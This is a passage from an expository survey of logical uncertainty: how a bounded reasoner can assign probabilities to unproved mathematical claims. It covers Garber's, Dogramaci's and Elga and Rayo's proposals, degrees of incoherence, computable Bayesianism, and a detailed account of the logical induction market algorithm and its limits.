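Other philosophers limit the sentences that the reasoner considers. Garber does this in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* to address the problem of how evidence that is already known can support a theory. In the standard theory, evidence that already has probability 1 cannot change the probability of anything else. Yet in 1915 Albert Einstein became more confident in his new theory of gravity when he found that it accounted for an oddity in Mercury's orbit. He was already certain of the oddity, since astronomers had known about it for over half a century.

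According to Garber, Einstein learned a logical fact, that his theory implied the oddity. To represent this, Garber gives the reasoner a small language made for the problem. It has one sentence for the theory, one for the evidence, and one stating that the theory entails the evidence. This last sentence has no internal structure in the language, so the axioms don't fix its probability.

Suppose a physicist is certain of the evidence and divides the remaining probability as follows.

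| | Theory entails the evidence | Theory does not entail it |
|---|---|---|
| Theory true | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Theory false | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The theory starts with a probability of 0.3. Finding the derivation rules out the right-hand column, so the theory's probability becomes 0.2 divided by 0.4, or 0.5. It rises because the physicist had thought a true theory was more likely than a false one to entail the evidence.

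If entailment sentences had no structure, a reasoner could be certain of a theory and certain that it entails some result, yet doubt the result. Garber therefore requires the probability that A is true and entails B to equal the probability that A is true, A entails B, and B is true. He proves that this condition still allows every entailment sentence a probability strictly between 0 and 1, except those in which A is a tautology and B is a contradiction.

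The reasoner still has to be logically omniscient within the small language. That language contains every combination of its basic sentences formed with "and", "or" and "not", and the reasoner has to be certain of every combination that is true by its form alone. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1985 that some of these are extremely complicated. With a thousand basic sentences, finding them all would require solving large satisfiability problems.

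Haim Gaifman, who had worked with Snir on the 1982 framework, tightened the restriction in 2004. In his account, a reasoner with limited resources has probabilities over a limited stock of sentences, which can change with the context. Roughly speaking, these probabilities only have to respect the logical links the reasoner can establish within that stock. This avoids Eells's objection if the stock is small enough. However, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring object to restricted languages in general. They argue that people fail to see consequences mainly because reasoning takes effort, not because they lack the sentences. We still need an account of what a reasoner should do when it can express a thousand claims but hasn't worked out the logical links between them.

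### Why credences cannot respect only the obvious steps

One appealing compromise would require a rational reasoner to respect obvious logical consequences but allow it to overlook the rest. Nobody who understands the words should be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, but missing a consequence that takes a million steps to derive seems excusable.

No single set of credences can do this. Suppose A₁ obviously entails A₂, A₂ obviously entails A₃, and so on for a million steps. Respecting each step means that the credence never falls along the way:

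c(A₁) ≤ c(A₂) ≤ … ≤ c(A₁₀₀₀₀₀₀).

The last credence must then be at least as high as the first, so the reasoner has respected the million-step consequence too. Because long proofs consist of short steps, a reasoner that respects every short step at once also respects every long proof. Three replies to this difficulty each drop a different assumption behind it.

Skipper and Bjerring describe what a reasoner could come to believe with a limited number of inference steps, n, instead of requiring credences to respect any entailment at a given moment. If B follows from A within n steps and the reasoner's credence in A is 0.7, then the reasoner can reach a credence of at least 0.7 in B within n steps. For example, from 0.7 for "it rains", one step is enough to reach at least 0.7 for "it rains or snows". A conclusion that takes n steps to reach may have consequences that take another n, and the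 reasoner need not be able to reach those, so the requirement does not lead to logical omniscience.

The model suits a machine whose designers know how many inference steps it can take. But it describes only what a reasoner can do, so a reasoner that could take a step but never does breaks no rule, as the philosophers Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object. Skipper and Bjerring reply that nobody should draw every inference they can, since most of the results would be useless, and that a formal theory need not specify which inferences are worth drawing. This is a fair defence of their model, but it leaves the starting credences unexplained. If a proof needs 10^40 steps and the reasoner can take 10^30, the model doesn't determine how confident the reasoner should be in the conclusion.

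Dogramaci keeps requirements on credences but ties them to reasoning and to the reasoner's interests. If someone is considering two claims, is in a position to know that the first cannot be true without the second, and is less confident in the second than in the first, they must raise the lower credence or reduce the higher one. A detective who knows that the butler or the maid, but not both, committed the murder must revise the two credences until they add up to 1. No one has to derive consequences that they neither care about nor ought to care about. Someone may need a proof or a simple deduction to be in a position to know something, so these norms did not require certainty about Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone proved it.

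Dogramaci's norms do not determine which of the two credences to change, or by how much. They also require full certainty about what one is in a position to know, which is hard to apply because proofs can be wrong. Dogramaci mentions that Andrew Wiles's first public proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error. A flawed proof provides no knowledge, so the norm would not have applied to it, but readers who had not yet found the error couldn't have known that.

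The third reply drops the assumption that a reasoner has a single set of credences. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) begins with a puzzle about Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson. Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds, but Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note nearby. Suppose there are ten possible answers, a correct one is worth 100, and the slight effort of looking at the note subtracts 1. By common sense, Watson's expected value is 10 if he guesses and 99 if he looks. But under the standard theory he is already certain of the answer, so guessing is worth 100 and he should ignore the note.

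Elga and Rayo represent a mind by a table that lists a separate probability distribution for each situation. Each distribution obeys the usual axioms, and the person maximises expected value using the one available in their situation. For example, someone may know that "dreamt" is an English word, yet fail to fill in a crossword entry that ends in MT. They can use this knowledge when asked about the word, but the blank squares don't bring it to mind. Elga and Rayo add a condition under which obvious information becomes available in batches as attention shifts. They then apply expected value to the choice of what to think about next.

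Their theory gives sensible advice about thinking and looking things up, and it could describe a large system whose parts can't immediately access one another's results. But anyone who controls which situation the system faces can exploit it. If a ticket pays out when "dreamt" is a word, and the solver values it at 90 cents when someone mentions the word and at 20 cents otherwise, a bookmaker can sell the solver the ticket for 90 cents and later buy it back for 20. More importantly for a reasoner with an unfinished calculation, the table records the reasoner's probabilities in each situation but doesn't determine what they should be when no further information is available.

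### Degrees of incoherence

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, of Carnegie Mellon University, reject the attempt to weaken the logic. In a 2012 paper they reviewed three ways of answering Savage, and in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019) they defended the third again. The first relaxes the requirement that probabilities cover every logical combination of the claims.

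The second uses an idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined an assistant, the statistician's stooge, who withholds information. Someone who knows that a bet concerns a remote digit of π, but not which one, can coherently give each value a probability of 1/10. But Savage's gambler knows which digit it is, and would have to set that knowledge aside to use the stooge's method, which violates the principle that credences should reflect all of one's evidence.

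Their own answer is that a credence strictly between 0 and 1 in a mathematical fact is incoherent, as the Dutch book argument implies, but that incoherence comes in degrees. In one version, the degree is the largest sure loss a bookmaker can cause, divided by the total face value of the tickets. The person who gave 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain loses 20 cents on two $1 tickets, so the degree of incoherence is 0.1.

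To apply the measure to mathematics, suppose a reasoner knows that a quarter circle of radius 1 has area π/4 but has never worked out π. It wonders whether the area is more than 3/4, or equivalently whether π is more than 3. If it starts by treating every area from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its credence is 1/4. The claim is true, so a bookmaker can buy a $1 ticket on it from the reasoner for 25 cents and make 75 cents for certain, which gives a degree of incoherence of 0.75.

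The reasoner can reduce its degree of incoherence by numerical sampling. It picks 100 random points in a square with sides of length 1 and checks whether each lies inside the quarter circle, which takes two multiplications and an addition. Suppose 80 do. The ordinary rules for learning from evidence then raise its credence that the area is above 3/4 to about 0.86, and the degree of incoherence falls to 0.14. With 10,000 points, of which about 7,854 would normally fall inside, the degree would be far below one in a million. An unlucky sample can increase the incoherence. If only 70 of the first 100 points fell inside, the credence would drop to about 0.12 and the degree would rise to 0.88.

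This explains how a reasoner can learn from computation while still accepting the classical standard. It works best for averages and proportions, which the reasoner can estimate by sampling random points. To use sampling for one remote digit of π, the reasoner would have to assume that the digit resembles others that can be checked.

The measure also depends on what one divides the sure loss by. Dividing by the most the reasoner could lose on the ticket gives a degree of 1 for any credence in the true claim short of certainty. At a credence of 0.25 the reasoner loses the full 75 cents it could lose, and at 0.86 it loses the full 14 cents. On this version, sampling would bring no improvement until the reasoner became fully certain.

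Even with the more forgiving version, a reasoner cannot choose its credence by minimising its expected incoherence. Suppose its credence in some theorem is 0.6. Its degree of incoherence will be 0.4 if the theorem is true and 0.6 if it is false, so the expected degree is 0.48. If it moved its credence to 1, the degree would be 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, which lowers the expected degree to 0.4. Minimising expected incoherence would therefore push the reasoner towards certainty it has no grounds for. The measure tracks progress well when someone knows the right answer, but it does not determine how unsure the reasoner should be before it knows the answer.

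### Ideal norms and bounded norms

A dispute about what norms of rationality are for underlies these technical proposals. David Christensen and Declan Smithies, whose views Dogramaci discusses, defend logical omniscience as an ideal. Christensen imagines Kelly, who knows that she is near a wild grizzly cub and that anyone near one is in danger, but isn't confident that she is in danger. Her mistake is a failure of logic. If rationality means avoiding mistakes like hers, a perfectly rational person would make none and so would be logically omniscient. On this view, the fact that humans can't achieve this doesn't undermine the ideal, just as the limits of human chess players don't show that no better moves exist.

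Dogramaci replies that Kelly ought to care whether she is in danger, whereas most people have no reason to care about most theorems. He adds that a thinker can decline to form an opinion, while a chess player has to move. The second reply is weaker when a decision is due, because Savage's gambler has to accept or refuse the bet, and a reasoner with a deadline has to act on some view of the unfinished calculation.

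The philosopher Jennifer Rose Carr defends ideal norms in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022), arguing that norms adjusted to human limits depend too much on context and convention. To judge whether someone should have spotted a consequence, we have to decide which of their limits to hold fixed. We might allow for the size of human memory but not for poor schooling, or for both but not for tiredness. Different choices give different verdicts, and it is unclear what makes one choice correct. Ideal norms avoid the problem by setting all such limits aside.

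David Thorstad, who co-wrote *Tough enough?*, answered in *Why Bounded Rationality (in Epistemology)?* He draws on a tradition in cognitive science, dating back to Herbert Simon, that studies how reasoners with limited abilities should think in the environments they face. On this approach, a reasoner's limits and the time and effort that thinking takes are facts about the reasoner that help determine what it is rational to do, regardless of the conventions of ordinary speech. Ideals can still be useful for some purposes, but a bounded reasoner need not treat them as instructions.

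Coming closer to an ideal in one respect can do harm. Suppose two theorems are equivalent and both true, and a reasoner who hasn't noticed the equivalence gives one a credence of 0.5 and the other 0.9. On discovering the equivalence, it could lower the second credence to 0.5, which would make its credences more consistent with each other but further from the truth.

Carr's objection has less force for a machine than for a person, because engineers can state a machine's memory, speed and deadline exactly. It still has some force, because a superintelligence might be able to buy more hardware or rewrite its own programs, and someone would then have to decide which limits count as fixed. But under the ideal norm the right credence is either 0 or 1, which doesn't help a machine that hasn't finished the calculation and can't find out which. Pettigrew's position partly accommodates both sides.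 He holds that a reasoner should work out a logical fact when the expected benefit outweighs the time and effort required, so a reasoner that could think without any time or effort ought to be logically omniscient, but others don't necessarily have to be.

### Probabilities that a program can compute

Computable Bayesianism instead keeps the usual axioms and requires that a program can calculate the probabilities to any desired precision. Josiah Lopez-Wild, who co-wrote *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, has worked on this approach, as have Simon Huttegger, Sean Walsh and Francesca Zaffora Blando.

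The axioms as stated earlier cover only finite sums. Countable additivity extends them to infinite lists of mutually exclusive propositions, so that the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. De Finetti thought rationality did not require this. He wanted to allow a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, in which each ticket has probability 0 although some ticket is certain to win.

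Computable probability measures, however, must be countably additive. Suppose a program could calculate the probability that the lottery's winning number lies in any given set, when it can examine the set only by testing whether particular numbers belong to it. Given the set of all whole numbers, it must eventually stop and return an answer close to 1, having tested only finitely many numbers, say none above a million. Given only the numbers up to a million, it gets the same test results, so it again returns an answer close to 1. But this second set is finite, so its probability in a fair lottery is 0, and the program must be wrong about one of the two sets.

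The same reasoning shows that the probability of any infinite set must be the limit of the probabilities of larger and larger finite parts of it, as countable additivity requires. This conclusion depends on how the program receives the set. If the program also received a label marking the set as either finite or missing only finitely many numbers, it could correctly return 0 or 1 for every such set.

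A standard theorem guarantees that a Bayesian's credences approach the truth as data accumulate, except on a set of data streams to which the Bayesian gives probability 0. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando show that, for computable probabilities and suitable classes of questions, the streams on which the credences approach the truth are the algorithmically random ones. These streams pass every pattern test that a program of a certain kind can carry out. They also identify cases in which a program can calculate how quickly the credences converge.

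These results show that an idealised Bayesian can be a program, at least if its propositions concern something manageable, such as a sequence of observations. They do little to help Savage's gambler, because the digits of π are computable, and so a computable probability measure can give the correct digit probability 1. Requiring computability rules out probabilities that no machine could ever find, but it doesn't limit how long the calculation may take.

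### What a reasoner with a deadline can use

The earlier choice between A, a bet that a program outputs 1, and B, a small sure payment, is a practical test of these views. To maximise expected value, the reasoner only needs to know whether its credence that the program outputs 1 should be above 0.55.

Hacking's rule can sometimes settle this. If the program is R and the reasoner has read its code, the credences for P and Q force R's credence to be at least 2/3, so A is better. The reasoner doesn't need to find an exact credence for R or run any of the programs. Garber's and Gaifman's restricted languages and Dogramaci's norms can help in a similar way when the reasoner knows how the claims are connected. On all of these views, existing credences and known logical links limit other credences, which is useful to a superintelligence that has already established many such links.

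But those limits depend on the credences for P and Q. For a program with no known connection to anything else, the same views permit a credence of either 0.4, which favours B, or 0.6, which favours A. Skipper and Bjerring's model also permits either credence until the reasoner can reach an answer within its step limit. Elga and Rayo's rule selects an option, but only by using whatever probabilities the reasoner already has. In these cases, the philosophical accounts permit uncertainty but don't provide a probability to act on.

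Sampling provides credences when the question is about an average, and a computable probability measure provides them when there is time for the calculation. Neither helps a reasoner choose among credences for a particular calculation that it cannot finish or sample. One approach, logical induction, gets such credences from prices in a simulated betting market. Without some such method, a reasoner could obey every rule that Hacking and his successors propose and still have no more reason to pick A than B.

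## Logical induction: prices for unproved statements

Logical induction gives every sentence of arithmetic a probability and revises it as new proofs arrive. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues developed the method at MIRI and presented it in *Logical Induction* (2016). Rules like Hacking's constrain a reasoner's credences once it has found a logical link between two claims. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted the credences to be sensible earlier, while the reasoner only suspects the link.

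*Logical Induction* weakens the Dutch book argument's ban on all sure losses. It requires only that no bookmaker with limited computing time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

### The market and its traders

The method needs a deductive process, which is a program that outputs a finite list of proved sentences each day and never withdraws one. In the standard example, the list for day n, written Dₙ, contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A "day" is a numbered step, and the reasoner can do more computing on later days.

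The reasoner runs a market. Each day it sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence and must buy or sell shares at that price. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, like a ticket in the Dutch book argument. Its price on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the reasoner's credence in φ that day.

A trader is a program that places orders each day. Its computing time on day n must stay below some fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^10. Its orders can depend on all the prices so far, including today's, but their size must vary continuously with those prices. A trader that buys below 0.5 and sells above it must therefore taper its orders as the price nears 0.5, rather than switch abruptly from buying a whole share to selling one.

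Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, at 98 cents. A trader might buy four shares in the first sentence and sell three in the second and one in Goldbach's conjecture, paying a net $2.47. The arithmetic trades earn 55 cents as soon as the deductive process lists the relevant proofs. The Goldbach trade loses 2 cents if the conjecture is true and earns 98 cents if it is false.

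Many sentences remain unsettled for a long time, so Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every "world" that is still open. A world assigns true or false to every sentence, and it is open on day n if it agrees with Dₙ under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Like Hacking's personally possible cases, some open worlds are logically impossible. A trader exploits the market if the set of values

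{ value of the trader's holdings on day n in world W : n is any day, W is any world open on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound.

For example, suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader's worst valuation comes on day 9, when it has lost $4.50 in the worlds where the sentence is false. The proof rules out those worlds, and from then on the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

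A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms imply that φ or ψ is true but settle neither sentence. A trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every open world, even though the trader doesn't know which sentence is true.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no trader exploits it. The criterion does not require today's prices to be consistent with everything that today's list of proofs implies. For example, a machine that has all the clues to a sudoku but has not yet solved it can be unsure of the solution and still meet the criterion, as long as it does not keep losing money on such puzzles forever.

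### Finding prices that no trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can run such a market, whatever the deductive process. Their algorithm has four steps.

1. List the traders. No program can tell in general which other programs finish in time, so the algorithm pairs every program with every time limit and cuts it off when the limit runs out. The resulting list contains every permitted trader, and on day n the algorithm uses the first n.
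2. Cap the losses. For each trader and each whole-dollar budget b, the algorithm makes a version of the trader that shrinks its orders whenever they could lose more than b dollars in some open world.
3. Merge the traders. The algorithm adds all the capped versions together, giving trader number k with budget b the weight 2^(−k−b). The merged trader can lose at most $2 in total, because the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b is 2.
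4. Set the prices. The algorithm searches for prices at which the merged trader's orders for day n can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. Over all days, these gains add up to less than $1.

If any trader exploited the market, the merged trader would too, because it receives a fixed fraction of that trader's profits and loses at most $2 on everything else. But the merged trader's total gain stays below $1, so no trader exploits the market.

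The last step works only if suitable prices exist, and they depend on orders that themselves depend on the prices. To break the circle, Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule for adjusting each price:

new price = old price + number of shares ordered, cut off at 0 and 1.

Sales count as negative orders. Orders vary continuously with prices, so the result of this rule does too. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that any continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the merged trader buys shares in a sentence only if their price is already $1, and sells them only if their price is already $0. It cannot profit from either trade, because a share is never worth more than $1 or less than $0.

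A merged trader might order 0.7 − p shares in a single sentence at price p. At a price of 0.5 it orders 0.2 shares, so the rule raises the price to 0.7, where the orders stop. If the trader ordered 0.2 shares at every price, the rule would raise the price to 1. The exact fixed point may include irrational prices, so the algorithm goes through the possible lists of rational prices until it finds one that is close enough.

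### What the theorems guarantee

Garrabrant and colleagues derive a long series of results from the criterion, mostly by describing a trader that would exploit any market without the property in question. They show first that the price of every sentence converges, so the limit

P∞(φ) = lim Pₙ(φ)

always exists. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy one share at the low price, sell it at the high one and repeat this forever, never holding more than one share.

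The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. P∞ is 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence the axioms refute, and P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ) whenever the axioms imply that φ and ψ exclude each other. This is compatible with the earlier result that no program can compute such probabilities, because that result applies to the limit of the prices and a program only has to compute the prices for each day.

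Sentences that the axioms leave open end up with a price strictly between 0 and 1. This is because a trader could buy one share when the price falls to 1/2, another at 1/4, another at 1/8 and so on. It would never spend more than $1, but if the price fell to 0 it would collect an unlimited number of shares, all valuable in any world where the sentence is true.

#### Prices ahead of proofs

Getting theorems right in the limit is easy. A program could price everything at 0 and switch each sentence to 1 when its proof turns up. The more useful results are about prices before the proofs arrive. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be theorems that a program can write out quickly, however long their proofs are. Then

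Pₙ(φₙ) → 1.

Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. Let φₙ be the sentence saying that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. The deductive process can prove each φₙ only by running the program, which may take far more than n days. For all large enough n, the market still prices φₙ close to 1 by day n. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy shares when the price was too low, wait for the proofs and collect a dollar per share. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's formulas after checking enough of them, even when he could not yet prove the latest one.

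The market's prices also come to reflect how claims are related. As n grows, the day-n prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" for input n add up to nearly 1, even if nobody can tell which sentence is true. The same holds for any pattern of linear relations that a program can write out quickly. Patterns can take different amounts of time to learn, so prices that are consistent with some short proof steps need not be consistent with every million-step proof.

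#### Calibration

Good forecasters are calibrated: of the claims to which they give 80 per cent, about 80 per cent are true. To state the corresponding theorem, let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is a theorem and 0 if the axioms refute it, and give each day a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. The average error is

[w₁(P₁(φ₁) − t₁) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) − tₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

If this average converges as n grows, it converges to 0. The weights can follow any continuous rule that can be computed quickly from the prices, as long as their sum grows without limit. For example, putting all the weight on days when the price is near 0.8 gives the ordinary notion of calibration at 80 per cent.

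The average error need not converge, though. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block has its own remote digit of π, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. A reasoner that cannot predict the digits should give each sentence a probability of 50 per cent. After a block of a billion true sentences, its probabilities look much too low on average, and a later block of false ones may make them look much too high. Here the theorem guarantees only that the average error repeatedly comes close to 0. The average does converge to 0 if traders can learn whether earlier sentences were true before the market prices the next one.

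#### Beliefs about its own beliefs

A logical inductor can price sentences about its own prices. Let χₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.8. Then

Pₙ(χₙ) → 0.8.

The price ends up so close to 0.8 that no trader can predict which side it will fall on, and the share of these sentences that are true keeps returning to about 80 per cent. The logical inductor therefore avoids the predictable error of a forecaster that always assigns 1/2, although it cannot predict whether any particular χₙ will be true.

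Its prices also agree with what it expects its later prices to be. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, Garrabrant and colleagues define the expected value on day n as

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(X > (n−1)/n)].

If f(n) is a later day that a program can calculate quickly enough, the gap between Pₙ(φₙ) and the expected value on day n of φₙ's price on day f(n) shrinks to 0 as n grows. For instance, if the later price is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, today's price should be about 0.6. A related theorem about trust shows that, given that a logical inductor's later price for a sentence will be above some level p, its present probability for that sentence is at least about p.

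A reasoner could use this to decide whether to keep calculating. The earlier choice was between A, a bet that a program outputs 1, and B, a sure payment of 10. At a price of 0.6, A is worth 20. If more computing will move the price to 0.9 or 0.3 with equal chances, the reasoner can wait, then choose A (worth 80) if the price rises or B (worth 10) if it falls. Waiting is therefore worth 45 on average, compared with 20 for choosing A now, so the extra computing is worth up to 25.

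### The digits of π, day by day

Let Sₙ be the sentence "the 2^n-th digit of π after the decimal point is 7". A program can write Sₙ almost immediately, but every known way to find the digit takes at least about 2^n steps. Suppose the deductive process lists the answer on day 2^n, and no trader can pick out in advance a group of these digits in which the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem on such sequences then gives Pₙ(Sₙ) → 0.1.

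To see what enforces this, suppose the market starts badly and prices every Sₙ at 0.05 on day n. A cautious trader buys one share and waits for the answer before buying another.

| Day of purchase | Position of the digit | Day of the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | The digit is 4, so the trader loses 5 cents |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | The digit is 5, so it loses 5 cents |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | The digit is 2, so it loses 5 cents |
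| 16 | 65,536 | 65,536 | It gains 95 cents on a 7 and otherwise loses 5 |
| 65,536 | 2^65,536 | 2^65,536 | It gains 95 cents on a 7 and otherwise loses 5 |

If one digit in ten is a 7, the trader gains 5 cents per share on average, so in the long run it would exploit the market. But it makes its fifth purchase on day 65,536 and doesn't learn the answer until a day whose number has almost 20,000 digits. A bigger budget would let it hold more shares at once, but still only a limited number, and more than 65,000 mispriced sentences come up between its fourth and fifth purchases. Other traders may earn money on questions that the deductive process settles sooner and use it to correct these prices faster, but no theorem establishes how much faster.

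Suppose the market has learned the pattern by day 100, when S₁₀₀ comes up. This sentence concerns the digit at position 2^100, about 1.3 × 10^30, and its price that day is about 0.1. A trader that can take m^2 steps on day m cannot compute the digit until about day 2^50, while one that can take m^5 steps can do so by about day 2^20, roughly a million. Once a trader with enough money has computed the digit, its orders push the price towards 1 if S₁₀₀ is true or 0 if it is false. The deductive process lists the answer on day 2^100, and in the long run the price converges to the correct value.

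On day 100, the reasoner therefore has a probability to act on, whereas Hacking's rule alone would have permitted almost any credence. If the program in bet A outputs 1 unless this digit is 7, the price of "it outputs 1" is about 0.9, so A is worth about 80 and the reasoner should prefer it to B.

### How long the guarantees may take

All the results about prices on day n hold only from some unknown day onwards. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. For example, one could set every price to 0 on day 23. Any finite series of prices, however unreasonable, is therefore the beginning of some logical inductor. A physical reasoner only ever sets finitely many prices, so the logical induction criterion alone cannot rule out any series of prices it might set.

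The algorithm sets definite prices from day 1, so a defender could reply that it matters more than the criterion. But it limits each trader's profits only very loosely. The merged trader gains less than $1 overall and loses at most $2 on its other components, so it gains less than $3 from any one trader. It receives a fraction 2^(−k−b) of trader number k's profit, so that trader can gain up to 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars if a budget of b covers its losses. For trader number 1,000 with a budget of $1, the limit is more than 10^301 dollars. At 5 cents a time, this trader could profit from the same mistake more than 10^303 times. Different weights would lower the limit for some traders, and Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose their definitions for clarity, not efficiency.

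No redesign can make a general bound on the delay computable. Suppose a program could take any theorem and any small ε and calculate a day after which the theorem's price stays above 1 − ε. Another program could then take an arbitrary sentence and run two searches side by side, one for a proof and the other for an ε and a day, later than the one calculated for that ε, on which the price was at most 1 − ε. If the sentence is a theorem, only the first search can succeed. If it is not a theorem, its price converges to something below 1, so the second search succeeds. The program would therefore determine which sentences are theorems, which is impossible because of the halting problem. Useful bounds for narrower classes of sentences remain possible.

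Garrabrant and colleagues give no definite running time for their algorithm, because the time depends on the order in which it lists traders and candidate prices. They call the running time "abysmal" and say logical inductors are not meant for practical use. The step that caps losses has to find a trader's worst result across all worlds not yet ruled out, which is at least as hard as satisfiability. Checking these worlds one by one for 400 independent sentences would take more than the 10^120 operations that Lloyd estimates the universe has performed so far.

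Some of this computing time is unavoidable. Suppose a program could calculate the prices for each day n in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of n steps. A trader could then run the same program and trade on a sentence that is true exactly when its own price that day is below 0.5. The trader would buy if the price was below 0.5 and sell otherwise, gaining at least 50 cents every time. The continuity rule would not stop it, because it would calculate the price in advance instead of reacting to it. A logical inductor therefore needs more computing time than the traders it has to withstand. Designers can reduce the computing time by admitting only faster traders, but the market then learns fewer patterns.

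*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory also lacks an upper bound on what a reasoner with limited resources can achieve and an effective estimate of how much computation a given task will take.

### The delaying trick

A result from learning theory shows why a guarantee without a rate can mean very little. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) study the regret of learners that choose repeatedly among options whose payoffs they can only partly describe. Regret is how much less a learner earns than a stated benchmark. One might call a learner efficient if it runs in polynomial time and its average regret per round shrinks to 0. Kosoy and Pathak point out that a trick by the computer scientist Leonard Pitt makes this standard trivial to meet.

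Suppose a learner needs 2^k steps to process k observations. After T rounds, a delayed version uses only the first log₂ T observations, so processing them takes about T steps. This version runs in polynomial time, and its average regret still shrinks to 0. But after a million rounds it has used only about 20 observations, and it needs 2^100 rounds before it can use 100.

Kosoy and Pathak therefore call a learner efficient only if, for some fixed α above 0, its total regret after T rounds stays below T^(1−α) times a fixed power of the problem's size. With α = 1/2, the bound on average regret halves each time the number of rounds quadruples, so the learner cannot delay learning indefinitely.

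They do not discuss logical induction, but the trick works on part of it. A program could delay publishing a logical inductor's prices for each day until it had finished calculating them. The prices would still converge and be coherent in the limit. The results about pricing φₙ by day n would fail, because traders working at normal speed could profit from the outdated prices. Delay alone therefore cannot produce those results, but they still give no rate of convergence, so they do not meet a standard like Kosoy and Pathak's.

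### From prices to choices

A price is enough to calculate expected value when the reasoner's choice doesn't affect the sentence it is betting on. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that a full theory of choice needs more. A reasoner with a deadline wants to concentrate on the calculation that matters, but the logical induction algorithm can't direct its computation this way because it works through all traders in a fixed order, whatever the question.

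Another difficulty arises when a reasoner considers options it will not take. Suppose the reasoner is a fixed program. Its code then determines what it will choose, so "I choose A" is a sentence like any other, and if the reasoner is going to choose B, the price of that sentence falls towards 0. To find out how well A would turn out, the reasoner might use the conditional probability

Pₙ(A turns out well, given that I choose A) = Pₙ(I choose A and it turns out well) / Pₙ(I choose A).

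When both prices are tiny, this ratio can be badly wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of 0.12 divided by 0.01, which would be a probability of 1,200 per cent. Their definition therefore caps the result at 1. They have no theorem showing that such conditional probabilities are sensible when the axioms refute the condition.

The problem is especially relevant when programs deal with one another. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program exactly when it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. A FairBot with a time limit either finds the proof or doesn't, with no intermediate level of confidence. Levine suggests that a logical inductor's price for "the opponent cooperates" could serve as a graded measure of confidence while the search for a proof continues. But the opponent might be running a similar calculation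 about FairBot, so its behaviour could depend on what FairBot chooses.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids conditional probabilities by judging methods of choice on their results. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions, each with a finite set of options. At each step, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward (between 0 and 1), and then sees the actual reward. It never learns what rewards the other options would have given, and the theory does not assign values to those options.

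The agent chooses using a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. At each step, a hypothesis outputs a recommended option and a promised reward. The agent tests a hypothesis by taking its recommended option, and the hypothesis's record is the sum of (actual reward − promised reward) over its tests. Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions.

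- Its estimates are not too high on average in the long run. If αₜ is its estimate and rₜ its reward at step t, the average of αₜ − rₜ over the first T steps has no limiting value above 0.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have good grounds for rejecting it. At the times when the agent rejects the hypothesis, its record must fall towards minus infinity.

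Suppose that at step t the agent can either take a sure payment xₜ or bet on the 2^t-th binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly xₜ. Its record is always 0, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least xₜ. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the tests pay 0.5 on average, so this hypothesis's record rises and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.49. The same argument works for any promise below 1/2, so in the limit the agent's estimates must be at least the larger of xₜ and 1/2.

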